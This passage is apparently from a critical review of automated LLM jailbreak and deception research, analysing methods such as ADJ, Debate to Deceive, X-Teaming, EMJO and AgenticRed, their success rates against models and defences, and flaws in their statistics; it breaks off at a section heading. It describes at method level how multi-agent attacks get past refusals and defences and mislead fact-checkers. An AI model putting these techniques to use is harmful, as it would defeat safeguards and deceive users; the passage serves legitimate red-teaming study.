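The case for ADJ therefore rests on its experiments. The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench, which was also the source of TAP's test requests. Yu and colleagues report two measures. The harmful score is the share of requests for which GPT-4 judged the reply to be an instance of the harmful behaviour. The attack success rate, a looser measure, is the share for which the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, then the attack success rate. The "No defender" column shows the ablation, in which the attacker improves its strategies using only the evaluator's feedback.

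| Target | PAIR | No defender | ADJ, black-box | ADJ, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8% / 44% | 14% / 40% | 70% / 82% | 84% / 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 34% / 46% | 30% / 42% | 76% / 88% | 88% / 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 62% | 42% / 56% | 84% / 90% | 92% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 36% / 54% | 30% / 48% | 78% / 86% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% / 82% | 34% / 76% | 86% / 92% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% / 74% | 60% / 70% | 80% / 96% | – |
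| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% / 78% | 62% / 80% | 82% / 94% | – |
| Mean | 40% / 62.86% | 38.86% / 58.86% | 79.43% / 89.71% | 88% / 93.33% |

The paper's table correctly lists the ADJ averages as harmful scores of 79.43% and 88% and attack success rates of 89.71% and 93.33%. The paper's text swaps the two labels.

The black-box version's average harmful score is 23 points higher than that of the best competing method in the test, PAP, which applies 40 persuasion strategies written by people. Results were similar on HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, where the black-box version averaged 88% on the harmful score and 95% on attack success, compared with 56% and 68% for PAIR. The paper reports using 50 requests for this test too, but its figures include 94.29% and 88.57%, which are 33 and 31 out of 35. Some of the AdvBench figures for competing methods don't fit 50 requests either.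 For example, each of 50 requests would count for 2 percentage points, so PAP's harmful score of 47% on Mistral is possible only if it is an average over several runs.

The competing methods also did worse here than elsewhere. On GPT-4o, PAIR's harmful score was 36% and TAP's was 44%, compared with the success rates of 78% and 94% Mehrotra and colleagues reported. The two groups used different judging instructions, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in between, so both sets of figures could be right. But ADJ's harmful score on GPT-4o was 78%, so its lead over single-attacker methods depends heavily on which measurements of those methods one uses.

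The training in white-box ADJ contributes less than the space the paper gives it would suggest, because the black-box version achieves most of the improvement over PAIR without it. On the three open models that both versions attacked, the average harmful score was 27% for PAIR, 77% for black-box ADJ and 88% for white-box ADJ.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the training procedure one at a time. On those three models, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 86% without the Armijo rule and to 82% without the wavelets, both below the black-box version's 87%. The effect of the wavelets is hard to reconcile with the paper's own mathematics. The proof requires the translation into wavelets to preserve all lengths and angles. If it does, the shortest combination of the three directions is the same with or without the translation, so removing the translation should change nothing. Either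 the implemented wavelets don't have this property, or the ablation also changed something else.

The same ablation includes white-box figures for GPT-4o and Gemini, although outsiders can't change those models' parameters and the main table leaves those cells blank. The figures may come from training an open attacker against the closed target, but the paper doesn't explain them.

### Do the attacks survive defences that the defender never used?

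If arguing with a defender makes strategies robust, the attacks should also stay effective against other defences. Yu and colleagues tested them against four. The perplexity filter rejects improbable text. Retokenisation inserts irrelevant characters to break up an attack that depends on exact wording. RAIN has the model evaluate its own answer piece by piece as it writes, and semantic smoothing paraphrases and reorders the text, among other changes. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence reduced the average harmful score on AdvBench.

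| Defence | PAIR | TAP | ADJ, black-box | ADJ, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retokenisation | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RAIN | 19 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Semantic smoothing | 28 | 26 | 5 | 2 |

The perplexity filter results tell us little about debate, since readable prompts from any of these methods get through the filter. The results in the other rows are more impressive. Semantic smoothing cut PAIR's harmful score from 40% to 12%, but black-box ADJ's only from 79% to 74%. The defender could write only system prompt instructions, and none of the four defences is of that kind, so the robustness carried over to other kinds of defence.

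The comparison doesn't show whether the defender caused this, because it leaves out the version of ADJ without a defender. Multi-turn strategies, for example, may depend less on exact wording than a single prompt does, even if no defender has argued against them. Testing ADJ without a defender against semantic smoothing would answer the question directly.

### Is it the argument that helps?

Without the defender, ADJ's average harmful score drops from 79.43% to 38.86% and its attack success rate from 89.71% to 58.86%. Yu and colleagues call this version multi-round self-play and note that it performs much like PAIR, which has the same basic design. The harmful score drops on all seven targets, by between 20 and 56 points. These drops are far larger than chance would plausibly produce with 50 requests per target, and the effect is much clearer than debate's 14-point improvement to HarmTransform.

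The ablation also rules out some other explanations. ADJ used the same model as attacker and target, so GPT-4o attacked itself, while the researchers ran PAIR with its original settings and therefore, presumably, with a weaker attacker. If ADJ's lead came mainly from a better attacker, the self-play version should have kept much of that lead, but it kept none. The exact wording of the debaters' instructions doesn't seem to matter much either. When the researchers rewrote those instructions substantially, 11 of the 14 black-box figures on AdvBench stayed the same, and the other three moved by 2 points each. Such close agreement is surprising for a system that generates so much of its text by random sampling, so an independent rerun would be useful.

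Something about having a defender makes a large difference, but removing the defender takes away several things at once. The attacker loses the critique of its strategies, the only part that is debate in the ordinary sense. It also loses the score for how those strategies fare against a countermeasure. Each round has one debater instead of two, and half as many replies from the target.

The extra calls could matter a good deal. In API fees, black-box ADJ cost 2.1 times as much as PAIR on DeepSeek-R1, 2.3 times on GPT-4o and 4.3 times on DeepSeek-V3. An attacker could instead spend that money on repeated, independent runs of PAIR. If each run succeeds on a share *p* of requests, *k* runs together succeed on at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With PAIR's harmful scores, this upper limit is about 87% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99% on DeepSeek-V3, above ADJ's 80% and 82%, but only about 64% on GPT-4o, below ADJ's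 78%. More attempts could therefore in principle explain ADJ's lead on the DeepSeek models, but not on GPT-4o. Spending more is not enough by itself, since TAP cost more than ADJ on all three models and scored lower.

Extra feedback is harder to rule out. A score against a countermeasure shows the attacker which strategies are fragile, even if the attacker never reads the defender's reasoning. *Active Attacks* (2025) creates similar pressure without debate. It periodically retrains the target on the attacks found so far, so they stop earning a reward and the attacker has to look for new ones. It also resets the attacker from time to time so that it doesn't keep returning to the same weakness. ADJ's defender may also help by making previously successful attacks stop working.

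*ARGUS* (2026), a paper outside red teaming, includes an experiment that could be adapted to test this. Its system moderates advertisements by having one agent argue that an advertisement breaks the rules and another defend it. In one ablation, the agents gave their verdicts without their reasons, and performance fell on every measure. The equivalent test for ADJ would show the attacker the scores against each countermeasure but hide the countermeasures themselves. If the harmful score stayed near 79%, ADJ would be better described as testing against a changing defence than as debate.

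### One model in three roles

Using one model as attacker, defender and target makes the experiment neat but unusual. A real attacker would more likely use whichever model writes the best attacks, and a model may be unusually good at finding its own weaknesses. Yu and colleagues tested this by pairing each of four models as attacker with each as defender, with the defender model also serving as the target. The attack success rate averaged 88.5% when attacker and defender were the same model and 84.7% when they differed, so using the same model helped a little at most. Against Llama-2, Mistral was a more successful attacker (88%) than Llama-2 itself (82%). However, these figures count only the absence of refusal phrases, and the harmful score could have fallen further.

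The seven target models are old. Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and the most recent, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Their age also affects which models can play the attacker, because that role requires a model willing to write jailbreak strategies. A newer model that refuses can't attack itself without further training, so a different model would have to play the attacker, as in the mixed pairings.

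## Can two opposed debaters produce text that misleads a fact-checking model?

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses debate to mislead a fact-checking model, whereas HarmTransform and ADJ use it to try to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. A fact-checking model reads a claim with some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. The attacker supplies the evidence and wants the wrong verdict. The paper's method, D2D, needs only black-box access and produces ordinary prose.

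### Two sides and four phases

For each claim, one agent argues for the true label and the attacking agent argues for the false one. The first agent's arguments give the attacker objections to answer, but the fact-checker never reads them. This agent only argues for the truth, whereas the opponent in ADJ tries to block the attack.

The debate has four phases, adapted from a format for human teams. The agents first present definitions and facts, then the standard arguments and counterarguments, then new points and rebuttals, and finally summaries of their cases. In every phase, each agent reads the arguments so far, chooses a rhetorical stance and writes a passage in it. A judge model scores the writing. The false side's closing summary becomes the attack, so the attacking agent is also the synthesiser.

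In the tests on their largest model, Qwen3-32B, Huang and colleagues checked that the summary argued for the false label before showing it to the target, because the model sometimes wrote a fluent summary for the other side. Without this check, if the target returned the false label, the result would count as a success even though the summary had argued against that label. The check serves the same purpose as an intent-preservation check on a rewritten request.

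If the target still gives the true verdict, the attacking agent receives that verdict and rewrites its summary once. If the rewrite also fails, a new debate begins. D2D therefore uses feedback from the target, like PAIR but unlike HarmTransform, although each reply reveals little more than which of two labels the target chose.

### The game of logic, emotion and authority

The three stances come from classical rhetoric: logic (logos), emotion (pathos) and authority (ethos). Huang and colleagues treat the choice between them as a game like rock-paper-scissors. The table shows the payoff to an agent that plays the row's stance against an opponent that plays the column's.

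| | Logic | Emotion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0 | −α | γ |
| Emotion | α | 0 | −β |
| Authority | −γ | β | 0 |

When α, β and γ are positive, emotion beats logic, logic beats authority, and authority beats emotion. Two agents with the same stance draw. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so the matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign.

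No single stance is safe, since another always beats it. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture, with weights *w*₁ on logic, *w*₂ on emotion and *w*₃ on authority. Against an opponent that plays this mixture, all three stances must earn the same, and in this game that common payoff is zero:

- logic: −α*w*₂ + γ*w*₃ = 0
- emotion: α*w*₁ − β*w*₃ = 0
- authority: −γ*w*₁ + β*w*₂ = 0

The first equation gives *w*₂/*w*₃ = γ/α and the next gives *w*₁/*w*₃ = β/α, so the weights on logic, emotion and authority are proportional to β, γ and α. Each stance's weight is proportional to the amount at stake when the other two meet. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Huang and colleagues' appendix sets γ to 2 instead, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

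An agent can't see its opponent's stance, so it estimates the stance from the arguments so far. If it assigns a 60% chance to logic and 20% each to emotion and authority, the first set of values gives emotion an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 0 for logic and −0.2 for authority. The agent adds the judge's score for the writing, subtracts a penalty for time and tokens, and then raises the probability of stances whose totals are above the average.

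### Why the mixture circles

An agent that learns this way doesn't settle at the equilibrium. Suppose both agents start with equal weights on the three stances and the payoffs are again 1, 2 and 1. The expected payoff is then 0 for logic, −1/3 for emotion and +1/3 for authority, so authority gains weight even though it already has more than its equilibrium share of 0.25. As authority becomes more common, logic does better because it beats authority. Emotion then does better because it beats logic, and authority does better again because it beats emotion.

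Huang and colleagues prove that the path is a closed loop if the weights change continuously and the quality scores have no effect. Their proof follows the quantity

*H* = *w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + *w*₃ log *x*₃,

where the *x*s are the current weights and the *w*s the equilibrium ones. The rate of change of *H* is *w*·*Bx*, where *B* is the payoff matrix. Because *B* is skew-symmetric, this equals −(*Bw*)·*x*, which is zero at every point because *Bw* = 0. In the example, *H* is −1.099 for equal weights and −1.040 at the equilibrium, so a path that starts at one can't reach the other. Only the long-run average of the weights equals the equilibrium. If one stance reliably produces better writing, the centre of the loop moves, but the agent still circles it.

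Boone and Piliouras (2019) show in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that the same result holds for a wide class of zero-sum games in evolutionary theory. They also point out that it fails when learning happens in separate steps, as in D2D. Each step then overshoots slightly, and the path spirals outwards. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes this drift towards the edge, where some strategies almost vanish, as inevitable even when the equilibrium uses every strategy.

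Neither the loop nor the spiral has much time to develop in practice. D2D resets both agents to equal weights at the start of each debate, and a debate has four phases, so the weights change only three times before the last choice. The theorem about long-run averages therefore has little bearing on a single debate.

### Is there really a cycle?

Huang and colleagues assume the cycle when they set up the game. They say that which stance beats which is an empirical question and that their analysis doesn't depend on the cycle's direction. In an appendix, they look for evidence of the cycle by fixing each agent to one stance for the whole debate and running all nine pairings on each of 50 claims, for 450 debates. They split the measured advantages into a transitive part, in which some stances are simply better than others, and a cyclic part. The split comes from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric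 Zero-sum Games* (2019), which also explains that when there are cycles, an agent that improves against its latest opponent may not improve against earlier ones.

The cyclic part accounted for 87% of the squared size of the measured advantages, but no stance had an advantage of more than 2 percentage points over another. With about 50 debates per pairing, one debate changes the result by about 2 points. If the three advantages, one for each pair of stances, were random noise of equal size, the cyclic part would still reach 87% or more about 7% of the time. The experiment is consistent with either a weak cycle or no real difference between the stances.

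The debate game also differs from the attack because its payoff measures how well one stance does against another, while the fact-checking model sees only one side. An argument that answers its opponent well may also persuade a model that never saw the opposing argument, but the game does not guarantee this.

### Results with and without defences

The tests used claims from four public datasets: FEVER (general knowledge), HealthVer (health), CLIMATE-FEVER (climate) and SciFact (science). Qwen3-32B served as the debaters, the judge and the target. Each figure below is the success rate over 200 attacks. The known-answer defence uses a reference answer to detect manipulation of the model.

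| Dataset | No defence | Known-answer defence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| HealthVer | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| SciFact | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.3% |

The defence didn't block any of the 800 attacks it examined. Of the 24 failures in both columns, 13 were passages that didn't change the target's answer. In the other 11, the attacking agent declined to assert a clear health falsehood.

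Some of these successes would have happened without the attack. Huang and colleagues reran the target on 487 claims without any passage and estimated that it already gave the attacker's label in 23.5% of trials. They put the success rate on the remaining trials, about 1,224, at 99.0%. Even if all 24 failures were among these, the rate would still be 98%. The correction makes little difference when an attack nearly always works, but it can greatly change the measured success of a weak attack.

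The researchers also compared D2D with other attacks on four smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates with a genetic algorithm. In *ADMIT*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), one model writes a passage, then repeatedly tests it on a stand-in fact-checker and revises it. The table shows success rates averaged over the four models.

| Defence | AutoDAN | ADMIT | D2D |
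|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% | 97% |
| Instruction to resist manipulation | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing the input | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Known-answer | 0% | 54% | 92% |
| A language model as detector | 51% | under 1% | 100% |
| Checking the response | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The known-answer defence stops AutoDAN completely, and the detector stops almost everything from ADMIT. D2D gets past both, which is the best evidence in its favour. Fluency alone doesn't explain the difference, because ADMIT's passages are fluent prose too. However, D2D succeeded against Llama3.1-8B on 88% of claims without a defence and on 93.5% to 100% with one. It is odd for a defence to raise the attack's success rate, by up to 12 points here, and this suggests that the runs differed in some other way.

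All of these rates come from tests in which the target reads only the attacker's passage, which favours the attacker. Huang and colleagues say this matches a deployed fact-checker that takes in planted evidence without a matching rebuttal. Wu and colleagues used the same four datasets to study a harder case for the attacker, in which planted passages compete with genuine ones. When GPT-4o read ten passages, one planted passage reversed its verdict on an average of 38% of claims, and up to five reversed it on 68%. When it read five passages and the attacker had planted five, the rate was 85% or more. D2D's results come from the extreme case where the attacker controls all the evidence, and none of the five defences adds genuine evidence.

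*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that attacks on evidence often require strong control over sources, which is hard to get against fact-checkers that search the open web. But searching does not solve the problem if the sources are compromised. Wu and colleagues tested agents that repeatedly queried a knowledge base containing planted passages, and the attack's success rate rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as they planted more.

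### One agent or two

To isolate the effect of debate, Huang and colleagues ran D2D and a single-agent variant on 210 claims without defences, allowing up to ten iterations per claim.

| | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the first iteration | 16 | 104 |
| Succeeded in iterations 2 to 10 | 22 | 64 |
| Failed | 172 | 42 |
| Success rate | 18% | 80% |
| Reported mean iterations to success | 8.54 | 2.77 |
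| Total time | 3 hours | 30 minutes |

The debaters succeeded on 104 claims in their first iteration, while the single agent succeeded on 38 in ten iterations. Extra attempts don't easily explain this gap, although one iteration of debate involves at least eight passages, four from each side.

The single agent looks broken. It succeeded on 18% of claims, but the target in the Qwen3-32B tests gave the attacker's label 23.5% of the time with no passage, so the attack may be worse than no attack. The two experiments may have used different targets, but the success rate could also be this low if the single agent often argued for the wrong side. Its first attempts succeeded on under 8% of claims, while Wu and colleagues report that 41% of ADMIT's first attempts fooled ADMIT's stand-in fact-checker, which also had opposing passages to read. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether their variant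 kept the stances, the four phases or the stance check, so the comparison may measure the loss of several components.

The reported iteration counts are also inconsistent. A single agent with 16 first-iteration successes and 22 later ones can't average more than 6.2 iterations per success, even if every later success took all ten. Its reported average of 8.54 therefore makes sense only if failures are included as ten iterations each, while the 2.77 for debate makes sense only if they are left out. Counted consistently, the averages are roughly 1.9 for the single agent and 2.8 for debate over successes alone, or 8.5 and 4.2 with failures included. Debate succeeds on many more claims, but it averages fewer iterations only when failures are included.

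### Removing the game or a phase

Two other ablations keep the debate but remove parts of it. One removes the game-theoretic module and uses 80 attacks per defence. The other removes one phase at a time and uses 20 FEVER claims and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the success rate for each version.

| Defence | No game | No opening facts | No standard arguments | No rebuttals | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
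| None | 75% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Instruction | 67.5% | 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Paraphrasing | 65% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Known-answer | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model detector | 0% | 95% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Response check | 71% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive choice of stance is essential for getting past defences, but another of their experiments makes that hard to believe. They replaced the learned choice with random draws and ran 800 debates for each version on FEVER and HealthVer. The learned policy succeeded 97.9% of the time, draws from the equilibrium mixture 96.4%, and draws with equal weights 95.6%. Choosing a stance with equal weights therefore lowers the success rate by about 2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 4. If the learned choice adds so little, the ablation's collapse to 0% against the detector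 probably has another cause. The ablation may have removed more than the choice of stance, such as the judge's scores for writing quality, or used a different model.

The size of the payoffs doesn't matter much either. On 50 claims, success ranged from 84% to 90% with payoffs scaled from a quarter to double their usual size. Two identical runs gave 82% and 84%. The researchers suggest that the payoff matrix is useful mainly because its cycle keeps the agents switching stances.

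The phase results are too noisy to rank the phases. With 20 claims, an observed 85% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The row of zeros is not noise, because complete D2D succeeded on 96.5% of FEVER claims against the same defence. Huang and colleagues infer that beating the known-answer defence requires all four phases together. That would be surprising, because the phases are so different and D2D without the game still succeeds on 36%. The zeros seem at least as likely to come from a difference in how the test applied the defence. Running the complete method on those 20 claims would help show which explanation is right.

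### What carries over to jailbreaking

A fact-checking model that accepts a well-argued false passage has made a mistake but broken no rule, because its task is to follow the evidence. Safety training gives it no particular reason to refuse a verdict. Huang and colleagues describe D2D as improving arguments rather than bypassing safety alignment. A jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal, and the attacker can't do this just by controlling the facts, because the request itself triggers the refusal.

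Debate also suits fact-checking unusually well. A claim has two opposite verdicts, so each debater has a natural side to argue, and an attack succeeds when the target returns a particular label. A harmful request has no true or false side, so the opposing debater needs another role, such as the defender in ADJ.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that persuasive wording raised jailbreak success on every model it tested. Logical appeals alone succeeded on 31% to 73% of requests across six models, compared with 1% to 46% for GCG. The study built its prompts from a fixed list of persuasion techniques, without debate, so the results support giving agents persuasive stances more than they support having the agents argue with each other.

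Rhetoric can also distort the scores a debate depends on. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) sorts seven persuasion techniques under the same three headings, with flattery and pity under emotion, and describes how they can bias models that grade answers. If D2D's judge is open to the same bias, it may give higher scores to passages that flatter it, which may not be the ones that mislead the target. A jailbreak debate with a model as judge would have the same weakness.

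The attacking model's refusals stopped only 11 of 1,600 attacks here, probably because most of the false claims were harmless to argue for. Refusals are likely to be a bigger obstacle in jailbreaking, and they also limit which models can play the attacker in ADJ.

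## What do attack systems with several agents but no debate show?

An attack can use several agents without having them debate. HarmTransform's debaters all worked on the same question and answered one another's proposals, but other systems divide the labour, so that one agent plans, another writes the prompts and another scores the target's replies. Each of these agents takes what it receives as given, whether that is a plan to carry out or a score to improve, whereas a debater can reject a rival proposal and defend its own.

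TAP has a simple division of labour, in which an evaluator discards prompts and the attacker never contests its decisions. ADJ is between this and debate, because its attacker and defender have different roles but respond to each other. Systems without debate are a useful comparison because they also use extra model calls, but for planning, memory and feedback from the target. If they succeed as often as debating systems, some of the success attributed to debate may be due to planning, memory or feedback.

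### X-Teaming: four roles and a conversation

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack carried out over a conversation. A planner writes several plans, each leading from a neutral topic to the harmful request. An attacker follows one plan and bases each message on the target's replies so far. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance), and a 5 counts as a success. If the score drops from one step of the plan to the next, a prompt optimiser rewrites the message using the verifier's score and explanation. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

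Two models fill these four roles. GPT-4o plans and verifies, and the open model Qwen-2.5-32B writes and optimises the messages. No agent proposes an alternative to another agent's plan, and the attacker can't dispute a score.

In the main setting, X-Teaming tries up to ten plans per request with up to seven turns each. Rewritten messages count towards the seven, so the limit is 70 queries to the target, below PAIR's 90. For the Claude models, the researchers raised the limits to 50 plans and ten turns, for a maximum of 500 queries. The table shows success rates on the HarmBench test set. Crescendo and ActorAttack are earlier attacks that also spread the request over a conversation.

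| Target | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 46.0% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 36.0% | 62.0% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 68.6% | 98.1% |

X-Teaming beats PAIR by a wide margin in every comparison, but its lead over ActorAttack ranges from zero to 45 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 159 requests, so its lead over ActorAttack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about two requests, and it needed the larger limits to achieve that. With the same limits, it succeeded on 96.2% of requests against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

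The number of queries per jailbreak varies even more between target models than the success rate does. Successful attacks on GPT-4o took an average of 1.61 plans, and the final conversation lasted about four turns. If failed plans used all their turns and failed requests used all 70 queries, the attack made about 13 queries for every jailbreak it found. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successful attacks took 11 plans on average, the same calculation gives about 340. Neither figure includes calls to the planner, attacker, verifier and optimiser.

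These rates may also depend on the targets' settings. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which uses X-Teaming as a comparison method, notes that the original tests mostly used models with little or no protection. In its own tests, it adds a protective prompt to every target.

### Planning, turns or feedback?

Rahman and colleagues separately varied the number of plans, turns and rewrites in attacks on a version of Llama-3 8B that had extra training to resist multi-turn attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so each request would account for about 2.4 percentage points.

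Only one of these experiments removes an agent. Without the prompt optimiser, ten plans of seven turns succeeded on 70.7% of requests (29 of 41). Allowing one rewrite whenever the score dropped raised this to 92.7% (38 of 41). Two rewrites gave 97.6%, while three or four gave 90.2%. Rewrites use up turns, so the gain didn't come from a higher limit on queries. The optimiser has the advantage of using the target's last reply and an explanation of what was wrong with it, so this is fairly good evidence that feedback helps.

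But the success rate rose just as much without the optimiser. With no rewrites, the attack also succeeded on 92.7% of requests when it had eight turns instead of seven, and on 97.6% when it had seven turns and 40 plans instead of ten. Adding an agent was therefore one of several ways to get from about 70% to over 90%, and the others only gave the attacker more attempts. An eighth turn alone is unlikely to explain nine more successes, so some of the difference is probably variation between runs. Two runs of Rahman and colleagues' main setting against this target, reported in different parts of the paper, gave 95.1% and 90.2%.

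The researchers take the result for 40 plans as evidence that an attack needs diverse strategies. They may be right, but the experiment changes both the number of attempts and their diversity. If every request had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, four times as many attempts would raise 70.7% to over 99% without any increase in diversity. A natural control would be to run one plan 40 times.

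X-Teaming produces varied plans without debate. Its planner writes them in sets of ten and receives the previous set before writing the next, with instructions to avoid overlap. On a scale where 0 means identical and higher values mean less similar, its plans averaged 0.702, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack. This comparison is loose because the two methods' plans contain different kinds of text. The messages the attackers sent are easier to compare, and their scores were closer, at 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorAttack. Still, a single model with access to its earlier proposals seems able to supply much of the variety expected from several debaters.

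No experiment removes the planner or the verifier, or gives all four jobs to one agent. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks conversation attacks into modules, makes the planner look less distinctive because it describes X-Teaming and another attack, ActorBreaker, in much the same terms. Both attacks generate a starting idea, build a conversation around it and restart with a different idea if the conversation fails. X-Teaming's ideas are more structured, but both restart by a fixed rule, which needs no discussion between agents.

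### A memory shared across requests

X-Teaming's planner starts afresh with each harmful request. In *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) add an "experience bank" that stores successful prompts and reusable strategy patterns for later requests. Their system, EMJO, has an attacker, an analyser and a judge, which repeatedly probe the target, evaluate the result and revise the prompt.

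The analyser is the part closest to a debater, because it comes between the result and the attacker's revision. But its job differs from the attacker's, and it has no rival prompt to defend.

Han and colleagues report a success rate up to 11 percentage points higher than existing black-box methods and an average query cost up to 7.9 times lower, across two benchmark datasets. Both figures are best cases and may not come from the same target or competing method. Because the comparisons are between complete systems, they don't show how much of the improvement comes from having three agents and how much comes from the bank.

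A memory would explain the lower number of queries more obviously than the other gain, because an attacker that starts from a strategy that has worked before should need fewer attempts. But the size of the reduction depends on how many requests share the memory. Suppose that filling the memory takes 2,000 queries, after which each request takes 5 queries instead of 40. For 50 requests, the total is 2,250 queries with the memory and 2,000 without it. For 500 requests, it is 4,500 with the memory and 20,000 without it. An average that leaves out the queries used to fill the memory would show an eightfold reduction in both cases.

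A bank also makes the test requests depend on one another. If one pattern works for many requests, the attack may have found the same weakness in the target repeatedly. This is more useful to an attacker than to a developer who wants to know how many different weaknesses there are.

### Agents that learn from the target's replies

*MazeBreaker*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, uses several agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The name refers to a rat that has no map of a maze and must learn the way out by trial and error.

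It appears to be a later version of a system that Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe with the same comparison in *PathSeeker*. PathSeeker combines a harmful question with a template, a reusable text that surrounds it. Two small models each choose from five kinds of edit, one for the question and the other for the template. A larger model carries out the edits, and the target answers the combined prompt. Both small models then learn from a reward based on this answer.

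Early on, almost every attack fails, so rewarding only success would give the agents little to learn from. Lin and colleagues therefore also reward replies that use a richer vocabulary relevant to the question, even if the replies are still harmless, and they use the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. They added the vocabulary reward after noticing in manual attacks that a target's vocabulary tended to expand before it gave a harmful answer.

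The system also has a memory. It returns successful templates to the pool, and 95% of the time it picks the template with the highest score, which depends on past performance. Otherwise it picks at random to keep exploring.

The two small models don't comment on each other's choices. Each picks one of five edits, which gives 25 combinations, and a single model could choose among the same 25. Splitting the choice may speed up learning, because each model has only five options to evaluate. Lin and colleagues list the edits, the reward and the choice of models for separate analysis, but not the split. Comparing the two models with a single model that controls both edits would show whether the split matters.

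PathSeeker had a higher average success rate than five competing methods over 13 models. *MazeBreaker* also covers 13 models and compares its method with six others. It reports especially good results on four commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and credits systematic learning from the target's feedback. This explanation concerns feedback more than the number of agents, and it is plausible because the reward is the only way either agent can learn whether an edit helped.

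### AgenticRed: a search over designs

People designed all the systems above, guided by their own ideas about what should help. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) let a language model design the systems instead. GPT-5 acts as a "meta agent" that writes programs, each a complete attack system with its own prompts, loops and roles. It receives an archive of earlier systems and their success rates, and its task is to write a better one.

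In each generation, the meta agent writes three systems. The search tests each on 16 harmful requests, keeps the best one and tests it on 50 requests before adding it to the archive. After ten generations, the search has kept ten of 30 systems. It also records which prompts failed and which succeeded, so that later systems can avoid repeating failures. A run takes about five days and costs $500 to $1,000.

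With only sixteen test requests, the measured success rate of a system whose true rate is 80% has a standard error of 10 points, so the search will sometimes discard the better design. Selection still seems to help a little, since the best result was 6 points lower when the meta agent wrote only one system per generation.

The best systems reached success rates on HarmBench of 96% on Llama-2 7B, 98% on Llama-3 8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. Adversarial Reasoning, a human-designed attack, reached 60%, 88% and 80% on the same models. No other human-designed attack in the comparison did better on the two Llama models, but AutoDAN-Turbo reached 83% on Qwen3-8B. Yuan and colleagues then tried the systems on commercial models that the search had never queried. The table compares the resulting HarmBench success rates with those of other attacks, which they took from an earlier study.

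| Target | PAIR | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | AgenticRed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 31.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 0.5% | 75.5% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0% | 10.0% | 47.5% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 42.5% | 94.0% | 96% |

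ActorAttack spreads a request over a conversation but does worse than PAIR on every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this technique alone doesn't explain X-Teaming's success. AgenticRed's systems do about as well as X-Teaming with self-contained prompts, so a conversation isn't necessary for that level of success.

The AgenticRed column shows the system from the search against Llama-2, which averaged 85% success over the seven commercial models in the table, with 324 queries per successful attack. A second system, from the search against Qwen3-8B, averaged 70% with 49 queries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the first system used 736 queries to the second's 53, and its success rate was 4 points higher. The search selected designs by success rate alone, and the meta agent was told that more iterations tend to raise that rate, so it is unsurprising that it selected a design that uses many queries.

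### What the search kept

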